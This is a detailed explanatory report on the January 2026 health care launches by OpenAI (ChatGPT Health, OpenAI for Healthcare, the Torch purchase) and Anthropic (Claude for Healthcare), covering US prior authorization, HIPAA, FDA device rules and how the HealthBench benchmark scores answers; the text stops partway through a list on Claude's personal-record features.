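# The January 2026 medical AI launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

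## Health chatbots and the rules for medical software before January 2026

Between 7 and 13 January 2026, three large AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each released products for health care. All three build large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started with a tool for patients. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, aimed its products at hospitals, insurers and the paperwork they exchange. Google released open models, which developers can download and adapt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorized any of the products for diagnosing disease.

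The launches are easiest to understand in the context of US health care, where private insurers pay for much of the care, one law governs the privacy of medical records, and another defines which software counts as a medical device.

### How many people were already asking

People put health questions to chatbots well before any of these products existed. The most detailed count is OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which the company published in the month of the launches. Its three headline figures measure different things:

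- **Share of messages:** more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concerned health care.
- **Weekly users:** one in four of the more than 800 million regular users sent a health prompt each week, or roughly 200 million people.
- **Daily users:** more than 40 million people asked a health question each day.

OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at any of the three, or how it distinguished a health question from, say, a request for a low-salt recipe.

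OpenAI did name a source for its narrower figures, an analysis of anonymized messages. Users sent between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, for instance to compare plans or understand a bill. These were a small fraction of the billions of health messages a week that OpenAI reported. Seven in ten US health conversations took place outside clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm local time. But clinic hours cover only nine hours of the day, so if conversations were spread evenly around the clock, more than six in ten would still fall outside them.

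OpenAI also counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general or children's hospital. It found an average of more than 580,000 a week over four weeks in late 2025. But the state-by-state counts it published for a sample month add up to about 555,000 for the entire month. One of the two figures is probably mislabelled, and the true weekly number may be about a quarter of the published one.

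OpenAI reported that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health or health care in the previous three months. This figure came from a survey, not message data. The survey question covered AI tools in general, and OpenAI gave no sample size.

All of these numbers come from a company with a health product to promote, and outsiders cannot check the message counts. Many people were also reading AI-generated health information without opening a chatbot, because Google places AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found these summaries on 84% to 92% of health searches, depending on the type of query.

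Doctors had taken up AI too. OpenAI cites a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, in which 66% of physicians reported using AI for at least one purpose in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. The share using it for paperwork (billing codes, charts or visit notes) rose from 13% to 21%, while the share using it to help diagnose patients rose only from 11% to 12%.

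### From a doctor's order to an appeal

A hypothetical patient has persistent back pain, and her doctor wants her to have an MRI scan. She buys her insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans. The doctor's clinic is the provider, a term for any doctor, clinic or hospital that delivers care. Her insurer is the payer, a term that also includes public programmes such as Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The doctor orders the scan in the clinic's electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart of the patient's history, results and notes.

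Her plan requires prior authorization for the scan, which means the provider must get the insurer's approval first or the insurer may refuse to cover the cost. Insurers use prior authorization to check that care is medically necessary and to limit spending. Someone at the clinic has to look up the plan's criteria, find the matching evidence in the chart (how long the pain has lasted, which treatments have failed) and send it in. Physicians and their staff spend 13 hours a week on an average of 40 such requests per physician, according to a 2025 survey in the AMA's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers' prior authorization promises*. The AMA campaigns against the practice and the hours are the doctors' own estimates, but the burden is clearly heavy.

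The payer then approves the request, denies it or asks for more information. If it denies the scan, it must tell the patient in writing within 15 days, or within 72 hours in an urgent case, according to the HealthCare.gov guide *Internal appeals*. Since January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many Medicare members choose, and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. CMS, the federal agency that oversees both programmes, did not apply those deadlines to marketplace plans but does require them to give a specific reason for each denial (CMS, 2024). The rule does not cover drugs.

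Payers usually answer before the deadline. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports a median response time of about one day for standard requests. Much of the delay patients notice may therefore occur while staff prepare a request or correct one that was returned.

Even after the plan approves the scan and the patient has it, the payer can still deny the claim, which is the clinic's request for payment. Insurers on HealthCare.gov denied 19% of claims from in-network providers (those under contract with the plan) in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Only 5% of the reasons they recorded for denials concerned medical necessity. Another 9% concerned a missing prior authorization or referral, and 25% were administrative, such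 as a duplicate claim or missing information. The largest category, at 36%, was "other".

A patient has 180 days to file an internal appeal with the insurer over a denied request or claim. She can add new evidence, typically a letter from her doctor. The insurer must decide within 30 days if she has not yet had the care and within 60 if she has. If the insurer refuses again on a question of medical judgment, she has four months to request a review by an independent outside reviewer. The reviewer has 45 days to decide in a standard case, and the insurer must by law accept the decision, according to HealthCare.gov's guide *External Review*.

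KFF found that marketplace patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials they reconsidered. Appeals of denied prior authorizations succeed more often. In Medicare Advantage, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials and at least partly won 80.7% of the appeals. Success rates are lower in KFF's metrics analysis, at 67% for Medicare Advantage and 43% for the federal marketplace.

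The people who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so reversals on appeal do not show that most denials are mistakes. KFF also points out that a reversal can mean either that the insurer should have approved the request at the outset or that the provider had left out a document. The second possibility makes the process attractive to software companies, because a program that reads the chart, compares it with the payer's criteria and identifies the missing document might prevent the denial.

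Some patients were already using chatbots for the last stage. Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, had ChatGPT find studies and case reports on a treatment that his insurer had refused to cover. He turned them into a literature review supporting his appeal and won in arbitration. OpenAI chose the story for its own report, so it is not evidence of how often this works.

Much of this work is moving facts from one computer system to another. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the modern standard format for this, gives each kind of information, such as a lab result or a prescription, a fixed structure that any compatible system can read. Under the CMS rule, payers must have a FHIR-based link running by January 2027. Through it, a provider's software can look up which services need authorization and which documents to attach, then submit the request and receive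 the answer.

AJMC's *CAQH Index Finds $20 Billion in Cost Savings Opportunities* (2026) put adoption of fully electronic prior authorization at 40%. In a pilot survey by CAQH, the industry group behind that index, 63% of medical plans were still building their FHIR links and only 20% of providers had begun.

### Whose hands the records are in

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, is the main US law on the privacy of medical records. Whether it protects a record depends on who holds it. According to HHS, the federal health department, the law binds healthcare providers that do business electronically, health plans, and the clearinghouses that convert data between formats. It also binds their "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data on their behalf. It does not cover health information held by anyone else, however sensitive.

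A hospital that wants to run patient records through an AI company's model generally needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with that company. Under HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013), the contract must set out what the company may do with the data and require it to safeguard the data and report breaches. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the data if feasible. A company that breaks these terms is directly liable to both the government and its customer.

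HIPAA stops protecting a patient's records once a provider sends them, at her request, to a consumer app that is neither a covered organisation nor a business associate, according to HHS's *Does a HIPAA Covered Entity bear Liability*. The provider is also not liable under HIPAA if the app later suffers a breach. The patient then relies mostly on the company's own privacy promises and general consumer law. HIPAA can therefore cover a file when a hospital uploads it to a language model but not when a patient uploads it to the same model.

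### When software is a medical device

US law treats any product, including software, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, according to FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. Congress has exempted some kinds of software, such as certain tools that support doctors' decisions.

How the law treats a program then depends almost entirely on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, describes intended use as the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what they say, from the product's design and from how they distribute it, so a disclaimer does not necessarily settle the matter. The law may treat a program sold to explain lab results in plain English differently from one sold to detect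 kidney disease from the same results, even if their code is identical.

Makers of devices that need FDA review mostly take one of two routes, which news reports often confuse. For clearance, also known as 510(k) after a section of the statute, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Approval is for high-risk devices and requires independent proof that the device is safe and effective. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* also describes a third route, called De Novo, for devices of low to moderate risk that have no comparable predecessor.

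By December 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,357 AI-enabled devices, according to Stanford HAI, and 77% of them were for radiology. Most came through clearance. These devices are generally narrow tools, such as software that flags one kind of abnormality on one kind of scan, and a chatbot that will discuss any symptom fits the scheme poorly. Authorization is also weaker evidence than it may sound, because only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from a randomized trial.

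### What the three companies had done by the end of 2025

Google had the longest record in medical language models. Its Med-PaLM of December 2022 was the first AI system to reach a passing score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and Med-PaLM 2 scored about 86% in 2023. In May 2025 Google released the first MedGemma models, which developers could download, including one that read both medical images and text. OpenAI had worked with physicians on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, and at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that an AI system at Penda checked urgent care visits in the background and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. Anthropic came last and started with research. Its Claude for Life Sciences, released in October 2025, linked Claude to laboratory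 software and research databases, and its customers were scientists and drug companies.

The Kenyan project was unusual because it involved real patients. Handler describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. In another experiment, researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", which did not change the medical reasoning required. Leading models' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

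## OpenAI's launches of 7 and 8 January

OpenAI was the first of the three companies to launch. On 7 January it introduced ChatGPT Health, an area inside ChatGPT where individuals could link their medical records and wellness apps and ask questions about them. It came with OpenAI's own privacy promises. On 8 January the company introduced the similarly named OpenAI for Healthcare, a set of products for hospitals and software developers. The hospital products came with the option of a business associate agreement (BAA) under HIPAA.

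OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced that the company would first admit a small group of users from a waitlist. People on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could join the waitlist unless they lived in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Health worked on the web and on iPhones but not yet on Android, and only adults in the United States could link medical records. OpenAI said it planned to admit all users "in the coming weeks", but it did not open Health to US adults in general until 23 July, after a redesign.

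### From a cholesterol question to an answer

One of OpenAI's sample questions was "How's my cholesterol trending?" To answer it, ChatGPT Health could fetch the user's results, which users of ordinary ChatGPT had to type in or upload themselves.

She starts by choosing to connect her medical records and signing in to the online portal of each provider she wants to include. OpenAI gets the records through b.well, a company whose network links apps to health records. b.well (2026) said the network covered more than 2.2 million providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources.

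Once she has given permission, b.well retrieves the records over FHIR links. They may arrive in different forms. One clinic might send LDL ("bad") cholesterol as a labelled number, while another mentions it in a discharge note. b.well's software cleans and standardizes the data, then condenses it into material for the model to read, including a patient summary, trends in lab results, clinical notes and care plans. A model is slower and costs more to run the more text it reads. b.well says condensing the data allows answers within seconds, even from years of records.

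She can also supply the numbers by uploading a lab report or linking Function, which sells blood tests directly to consumers. She can link Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, and choose which categories to share. OpenAI described Apple Health as a source of movement, sleep and activity data, which might help explain a change in her cholesterol but would not include the readings.

When she asks her question, ChatGPT can draw on the linked data automatically and cite the records. If it finds LDL readings of 128, 141 and 163 milligrams per decilitre from three annual tests, it can point out the rise, explain what LDL is and suggest questions for her next appointment. But if she had a fourth test at a clinic she has not linked, the trend will be out of date. OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* advises users to try linking again or wait if a linked provider's records do not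 appear. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether ChatGPT would warn her about a gap in the data.

OpenAI stated that Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a phrase that is relevant to whether the law treats it as a medical device. The story the company told at launch came close to describing such a use. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (Goldman, 2026) describes a press preview at which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, recalled being in hospital with a kidney stone and an infection. A junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against the medical history she had given ChatGPT, which warned that the drug could reactivate a dangerous earlier infection. Simo said the doctor was relieved, having only a few minutes per patient and records that made such a history hard to see.

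The story explains the product's appeal better than the cholesterol question does. It also involves choosing a treatment, and it is a single success that the company picked for a launch.

### What could leave the Health area

OpenAI kept Health chats, files, linked apps and memories (details the chatbot retains between conversations) separate from the rest of ChatGPT. ChatGPT could use ordinary chats to inform an answer in Health, for instance by taking account of a user's recent move, but it could not use anything from Health in an ordinary chat.

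The rule can leave ordinary ChatGPT without what it needs to answer a health question safely. If the woman with rising cholesterol has told ordinary ChatGPT that she is training for a half marathon, Health can take that into account. But if she then tells Health that she has started a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, ordinary ChatGPT will not have that information. She might later ask it whether to drink more grapefruit juice, which interacts with some statins, and get an answer that doesn't account for her prescription. ChatGPT could reduce this risk by offering to move a health question into Health, but she might decline or the model might not recognize the question as medical.

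The separation between Health and the rest of ChatGPT did not stop data from reaching outside companies whose apps the user turned on. Third-party apps were off by default in Health, even if the user had already linked them to ordinary ChatGPT. Once the user turned one on, it could receive relevant parts of their Health conversation, along with basic information such as their IP address and approximate location. If a user asked Instacart, a grocery delivery service, to turn a low-cholesterol meal plan into a shopping list, the company could learn something about the user's health from the request.

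According to OpenAI, a user had to take several steps to delete all her medical information. Disconnecting her medical records cut off access and deleted the copies at b.well. She also had to delete any chats and memories that mentioned her results, and deleting a chat did not disconnect her records.

OpenAI said it did not use Health conversations for advertising or to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products. Its help page states the training promise without qualification in several places, but one answer adds "by default" and does not explain what would change the default. These commitments were company policies, and OpenAI acknowledged that HIPAA did not apply to ChatGPT Health. It offered no business associate agreement (BAA) for the product.

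### The physicians' part

OpenAI said it had worked over two years with more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They had given feedback on the models' answers more than 600,000 times across 30 areas of focus, an average of about 2,300 times per physician, or roughly three times a day. OpenAI said their work shaped how urgently the model tells people to see a clinician and how much it simplifies explanations. It did not say how much the answers had changed as a result.

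Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* that 260 clinicians and 600,000 outputs "may not be nearly sufficient" to anticipate the gross and subtle errors that can occur. Wolters Kluwer sells a competing AI tool for clinicians, so Bonis had a commercial reason to be sceptical, but the scale supports the point. Each day 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question, and 600,000 is only 1.5% of that number. A sample of that size can reveal common mistakes but is much less likely to reveal one that occurs only with an unusual combination of drugs.

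### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI also turned its physicians' judgments into a public test, HealthBench, which it released in 2025 and used to evaluate the model behind ChatGPT Health. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a patient or a clinician. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model grades it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria in total, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

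The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, missing context and communication suited to the reader's expertise. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and whether the reply follows instructions.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something the reply should do, and negative points penalize something it should not. The grader decides only whether the reply meets each criterion, so there is no partial credit. The score for one conversation, as Shi and colleagues set it out, is:

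**Conversation score = (sum of the points for all criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (sum of all positive points available)**

The overall score is the average of the conversation scores, or zero if that average is negative. Each conversation has equal weight, however many criteria it has.

An invented set of criteria for the cholesterol question shows the arithmetic:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Counted |
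|---|---|---|---|
| Says that LDL rose at each test | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Explains LDL in plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Asks about other risks, such as smoking or high blood pressure | +5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests discussing the rise with a doctor | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Tells the user to change a prescribed dose without asking a doctor | −8 | No | 0 |

The reply earns 15 of the 20 positive points and scores 0.75. If it also included advice to double the user's statin dose, it would meet the last criterion and lose 8 points, lowering the score to 7 ÷ 20, or 0.35.

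OpenAI cautioned in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026) against reading its HealthBench scores as percentage accuracy. A score of 0.75 does not mean that three-quarters of a reply is correct. A reply can also make up for points missed on one quality with points earned on another. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician wrote that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis was deteriorating and losing oxygen. The assistant suggested drugs and oxygen but did not make the emergency referral that the criteria required. It got none of the 5 points for the referral and all 5 for a relevant reply, so it scored 0.5. A reply that made the referral but asked for needless details would have scored the same.

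Negative criteria can correct for this. In another of their examples, a patient with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, had a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. The assistant recommended fluids, which earned 7 points. It did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it missed 10 points and received a separate penalty of 10. It also missed 8 points by omitting a specific drug dose. Those four criteria total −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

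Ravichandran and colleagues' published scoring procedure changes each negative score to zero before averaging, while the formula above keeps it negative, which lowers the average. Averaging the haemophilia reply with the 0.75 for the cholesterol reply gives 0.375 under their procedure and 0.315 under the formula. They reported 0.68 for their assistant on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, against 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of that lead may come from the difference in scoring.

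### What the score cannot show about patients

OpenAI produced the HealthBench conversations through synthetic generation and through people trying to make models fail, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains. No patients took part. The grader assesses only the model's reply, so it cannot measure whether a real person would have understood the advice or gone to hospital, or whether her health would have improved. HealthBench also tests a model only on the text in the conversation, and does not test whether b.well retrieved the right cholesterol results.

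Physicians also do not always agree on what a good reply is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. The rate was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for cases where the model might need to ask for more information.

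Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained little of this disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over the borderline ones. In the conversations that physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test cases with fuller context and clearer wording might therefore produce somewhat more agreement, although these problems accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

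OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building auditable clinical models, reports results with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead. Gemma also matched physicians' judgments about as well as other physicians did, but it scored OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the Hard set. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even when both graders look reliable.

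The weights are also open to question. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing benchmark, argues that HealthBench ranks some criteria above others without a clear reason and without formally tying them to medical evidence. A high average can also hide bad replies, and the worst reply matters more than the average when a patient has chest pain. Worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

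OpenAI addressed one of these weaknesses in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which draws on conversations that physicians had with chatbots. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, deliberately favouring difficult ones. GPT-5.4, running in a later OpenAI product for clinicians, scored 59.0. According to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, physicians' written answers scored 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. Without the clinician product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, close to the 47.0 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

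The result is strong evidence that the models can write what physicians ask for in a good answer. But OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and the tasks contain no patient outcomes. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on the same benchmark, warns that such results are no substitute for clinician-led trials or studies of real-world outcomes. Running the test correctly also takes care. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 63.4 at launch, according to the software company Vellum, but in September 2026 OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluations.

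### OpenAI for Healthcare

On 8 January, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of the chatbot for clinicians, administrators and researchers. The announcement also covered its existing API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI said that thousands of organisations had already set up the API for use under HIPAA, including Abridge and Ambience, whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into notes.

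OpenAI named eight institutions that were already introducing ChatGPT for Healthcare. Three were the hospital networks HCA Healthcare, Baylor Scott & White Health and AdventHealth. The other five were Stanford Medicine Children's Health, Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai, the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, and the University of California, San Francisco.

OpenAI did not say how widely any of the listed institutions used the product, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals* pointed out. Boston Children's had already worked with a custom tool built on OpenAI's models.

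A clinician could ask a medical question and receive an answer that drew on research papers, public health guidance and clinical guidelines. The answer gave each source's title, journal and date so that the clinician could check it. Fierce Healthcare noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had safeguards against invented sources, which language models are known to produce. By contrast, Wolters Kluwer's tool draws only on material that the company's experts have written and reviewed.

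Hospitals could also connect their internal documents through Microsoft SharePoint, a file-sharing system. An answer about treating stroke could then follow the hospital's approved procedure as well as published research. Shared templates covered routine documents such as discharge summaries, patient instructions, clinical letters and prior authorization requests.

The clinic's staff could use a template to draft the insurance request for the patient with back pain whose doctor has ordered an MRI scan. They would still need the evidence from her chart, and at launch it was not clear whether ChatGPT for Healthcare could connect to an EHR. Without that connection, staff would have to find the relevant notes and copy them across, which is much of the work of preparing the request.

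The rest of the product was for the hospital's IT and legal departments. Administrators could give each role different access, and staff could sign in with their existing hospital accounts. OpenAI offered logs of who had done what, encryption keys that the hospital controlled and a choice of where to store data. It would also sign a BAA, and it said it did not train models on the content. A hospital needs most of these controls to put patient records into a chatbot.

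OpenAI used the Penda Health study from Kenya to support the launch. Ravichandran and colleagues cite figures of 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI tool. The study tested a different tool, which checked clinicians' work in primary care, so its results cannot be applied directly to a US hospital or to a patient using ChatGPT Health alone.

OpenAI's own December results only partly supported its January claim that the GPT-5.2 models behind the hospital products outperformed its earlier models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, scored 63.3% on HealthBench, against 64.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The newer model did slightly better on the Hard set (42.0% against 40.5%) and slightly worse on Consensus, a set limited to criteria that several physicians had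 agreed on (94.5% against 96.0%). OpenAI said in December that the two generations performed similarly. The chart it published in January covered only a subset of difficult professional tasks from Consensus. Both statements can be true, but a hospital that read only the January announcement would have expected a larger improvement.

### The purchase of Torch

On 12 January OpenAI announced that it had bought Torch, a start-up founded in 2024. Torch's app gathered a person's medical information from hospitals, laboratories, wearable devices and consumer testing companies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI acquires healthcare startup Torch to build out ChatGPT Health*, the app combined lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits. Torch's founders called it "a medical memory for AI". Four members of the team, Ilya Abyzov, Eugene Huang, James Hamlin and Ryan Oman, joined OpenAI.

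OpenAI did not disclose the price it paid for Torch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys Torch to bring unified medical data into ChatGPT Health* (2026) cites conflicting reports of about $100 million, from the news site The Information, and roughly $60 million, from the broadcaster CNBC. CNBC's figure came from an unnamed person familiar with the deal, according to BenefitsPRO's *OpenAI acquires health tech startup as it continues push into health care* (2026). HTN's *OpenAI acquires health data company, Torch, for $100 million* (2026) quotes a Torch co-founder, Aoun, as putting the price at "$100m+".

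The purchase addressed a problem already seen in the cholesterol question. b.well could retrieve records from the providers a patient had linked, but much of her medical history might be elsewhere, in a home test, a watch or something her doctor said aloud. Buying Torch gave OpenAI a team that had already worked on combining these sources. OpenAI also lacked exclusive access to b.well, since Google had announced its own partnership with the company in October 2025, as Goldman noted.

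## Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, 11 January

Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, just before the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference opened in San Francisco. The launch did not include a medical version of Claude. "These are not new models or even new products," Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. The same article mentions models trained specifically for health care, but the quotation is probably more reliable, because Anthropic credited the launch to its latest general model, Claude Opus 4.5.

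The release had three parts:

- connectors, which let Claude fetch information from outside databases
- Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and files that Claude loads for one kind of task
- "HIPAA-ready" access, which let hospitals and insurers put patient data into Claude under a business associate agreement (BAA).

Kauderer-Abrams said the company's focus was on organisations, not consumer health apps.

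Some of those organisations were already using Claude before the launch. One of them, the hospital network Banner Health, reported that 85% of its Claude users were working faster and more accurately, according to *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* (Buntz, 2026). Because Banner was an existing customer, the figure is not evidence that the new connectors save time.

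### What Claude could look up

Anthropic listed four databases for providers and payers. The PubMed connector already existed, and the other three were new.

| Connector | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CMS Coverage Database | Medicare's national and regional rules on which services it pays for | The rules of private insurers, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage plans |
| ICD-10 | Standard codes for diagnoses and for hospital inpatient procedures | The separate codes that doctors use to bill for their services |
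| National Provider Identifier (NPI) Registry | A provider's ID number, specialty, state licence number and address | Independent confirmation, since providers report these details themselves |
| PubMed | More than 35 million entries on biomedical research | The full text of many articles |

The gaps in the Medicare database matter most for prior authorization. According to its documentation, *CMS Coverage Connector*, the connector covers only Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care. The patient with back pain bought her plan on HealthCare.gov, so the database would not contain her insurer's criteria for an MRI scan. Her insurer or clinic would have to give Claude the plan's policy, which Anthropic said Claude could also use.

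Anthropic added two Agent Skills for health care. One helps developers write code that exchanges data in the FHIR format. The other guides an insurer's reviewer through a prior authorization request. None of the announced healthcare connectors linked Claude to an electronic health record (EHR), so a hospital or insurer would have to build that link itself or upload the patient's files.

### One request, step by step

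The prior authorization skill is for the payer that receives a request, not the clinic that sends it. Anthropic presented it as a template to adapt, and Anthropic's *Healthcare Marketplace for Claude Code*, where developers can install it, labels it a demo. It comes with a sample case, a biopsy of a 1.2-centimetre nodule in a patient's right lung. The steps below follow the skill's instruction file, *Prior Authorization Review Skill*.

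The reviewer uploads the request form, clinical notes, imaging reports and lab results. The form has one code for the diagnosis and another for the procedure. Claude looks up the diagnosis code through the ICD-10 connector, where R91.1 means a single lung nodule. It checks the procedure code on Medicare's fee schedule website, because ICD-10 does not include it. A doctor can sample the nodule through the chest wall or through the airways, and each method has its own code. If the clinic entered the wrong one, checking only that the code exists would not catch the mistake.

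Claude then looks for the coverage rule. It can search Medicare's national rules and, if none applies, find the contractor that handles Medicare claims in the patient's state and search that contractor's local rules. The skill's README file, also titled *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, warns that a commercial or Medicare Advantage plan may have policies that differ from Medicare's, and the skill will not have applied them.

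Next, Claude compares the rule with the patient's record. Suppose the rule covers a biopsy when a nodule is at least 8 millimetres wide and has grown since an earlier scan. Claude has to find the two measurements, recognize that 1.2 centimetres is 12 millimetres, and work out which scan came first. If it takes the size from the older report, it may conclude that the patient does not qualify. This step depends most on the model's reading, and an error can be hard to spot because the summary may look complete. The skill warns the reviewer when confidence in the extracted data falls below 60%, so it would not flag a misreading made with higher confidence.

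Claude also checks the doctor who made the request. The last digit of a National Provider Identifier (NPI) is calculated from the others, so a quick calculation catches most typing errors. The registry then returns the doctor's details, which Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude* describes as self-reported. An outdated entry could therefore cast doubt on a legitimate doctor, and a matching entry does not prove that a licence is still valid. The skill runs the provider, diagnosis and coverage lookups at the same time to shorten the reviewer's wait.

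Finally, Claude drafts a proposed determination and a letter to the provider. It can recommend approving the request or "pending" it, which means asking for more information. Anthropic's two files conflict on whether it can also recommend a denial. The instruction file calls for an automatic denial if the provider check fails, a code is invalid or the patient does not meet the criteria. According to the README, the skill never recommends denial by default. If a clinic mistyped its doctor's number, the payer's reviewer might see a draft denial under the instruction file and a request for a correction under the README. Payers can edit the decision rules, so they would need to check which version they had before using the skill.

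The payer's reviewer makes the decision. According to the README, the reviewer must confirm, reject or override each recommendation, and the payer remains fully responsible for the outcome. Anthropic's tutorial *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* likewise describes Claude's work as initial checks for a human to verify.

How well this protects a patient depends on how closely the reviewer looks. The instruction file states, without giving evidence, that review time will fall from 30–60 minutes to less than five and that 40% to 60% of clear-cut cases can be approved automatically. Its estimates for the two stages total four to six minutes, which leaves a reviewer little time to open the scan reports and check the measurements. Automatic approval is also hard to reconcile with the README's promise of human review, although a mistaken approval usually harms the patient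 less than a mistaken denial.

### What "HIPAA-ready" covered

In 2024 Anthropic would sign a BAA only for its API and told customers not to put patient data into its chat products. Agreements signed after 2 December 2025 can also cover Claude Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. This was probably the most important change for a hospital whose staff wanted to discuss a patient's chart with Claude.

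The main account holder has to accept the contract and switch on a HIPAA setting, which cannot be reversed from the settings page. Smaller Team plans and individual Pro and Max plans are not eligible. But Anthropic made the connectors and skills available on those plans too, so a clinic employee with a Pro subscription could install the prior authorization skill without an agreement permitting its use on patients' records.

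Even the Enterprise BAA excludes much of what Anthropic announced in January. By November 2026, Anthropic listed ordinary chat, file creation and web search as covered, but not Skills or any data that a connector sends to another company. Anthropic tells customers to process patient data only with covered features, so a payer following this advice could not run the prior authorization skill on a real patient's file in Claude Enterprise. It could put similar instructions into an ordinary chat project, which the BAA covers.

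The connectors are less of a problem. A separate company, deepsense.ai, runs the servers for the Medicare, ICD-10 and NPI connectors, but looking up a coverage rule or a diagnosis code does not require a patient's name. The organisation still has to make sure Claude does not include one in a search.

### Appeals and patient messages

Anthropic also promoted Claude for appeals against denied claims. Claude could gather the denial, the patient's records, the coverage policy and the relevant clinical guidelines, then help the provider write the appeal. This could be useful when the original submission lacked a document. Anthropic offered to help payers process appeals faster as well, so Claude might draft an appeal for a hospital and then summarize it for the insurer. If it misread the patient's records the same way both times, neither side's software would catch the error.

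Another proposed use was triaging the messages, referrals and handovers that reach a care team to identify those needing immediate attention. A reviewer sees every draft from the authorization skill, but if Claude gives a low priority to a message about chest pain, a nurse may not read it for hours. Anthropic gave no figures in its announcement for how often Claude missed urgent messages.

### Personal records in Claude

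The launch also included a smaller set of features for individuals. US subscribers to Claude Pro and Max could connect four sources:

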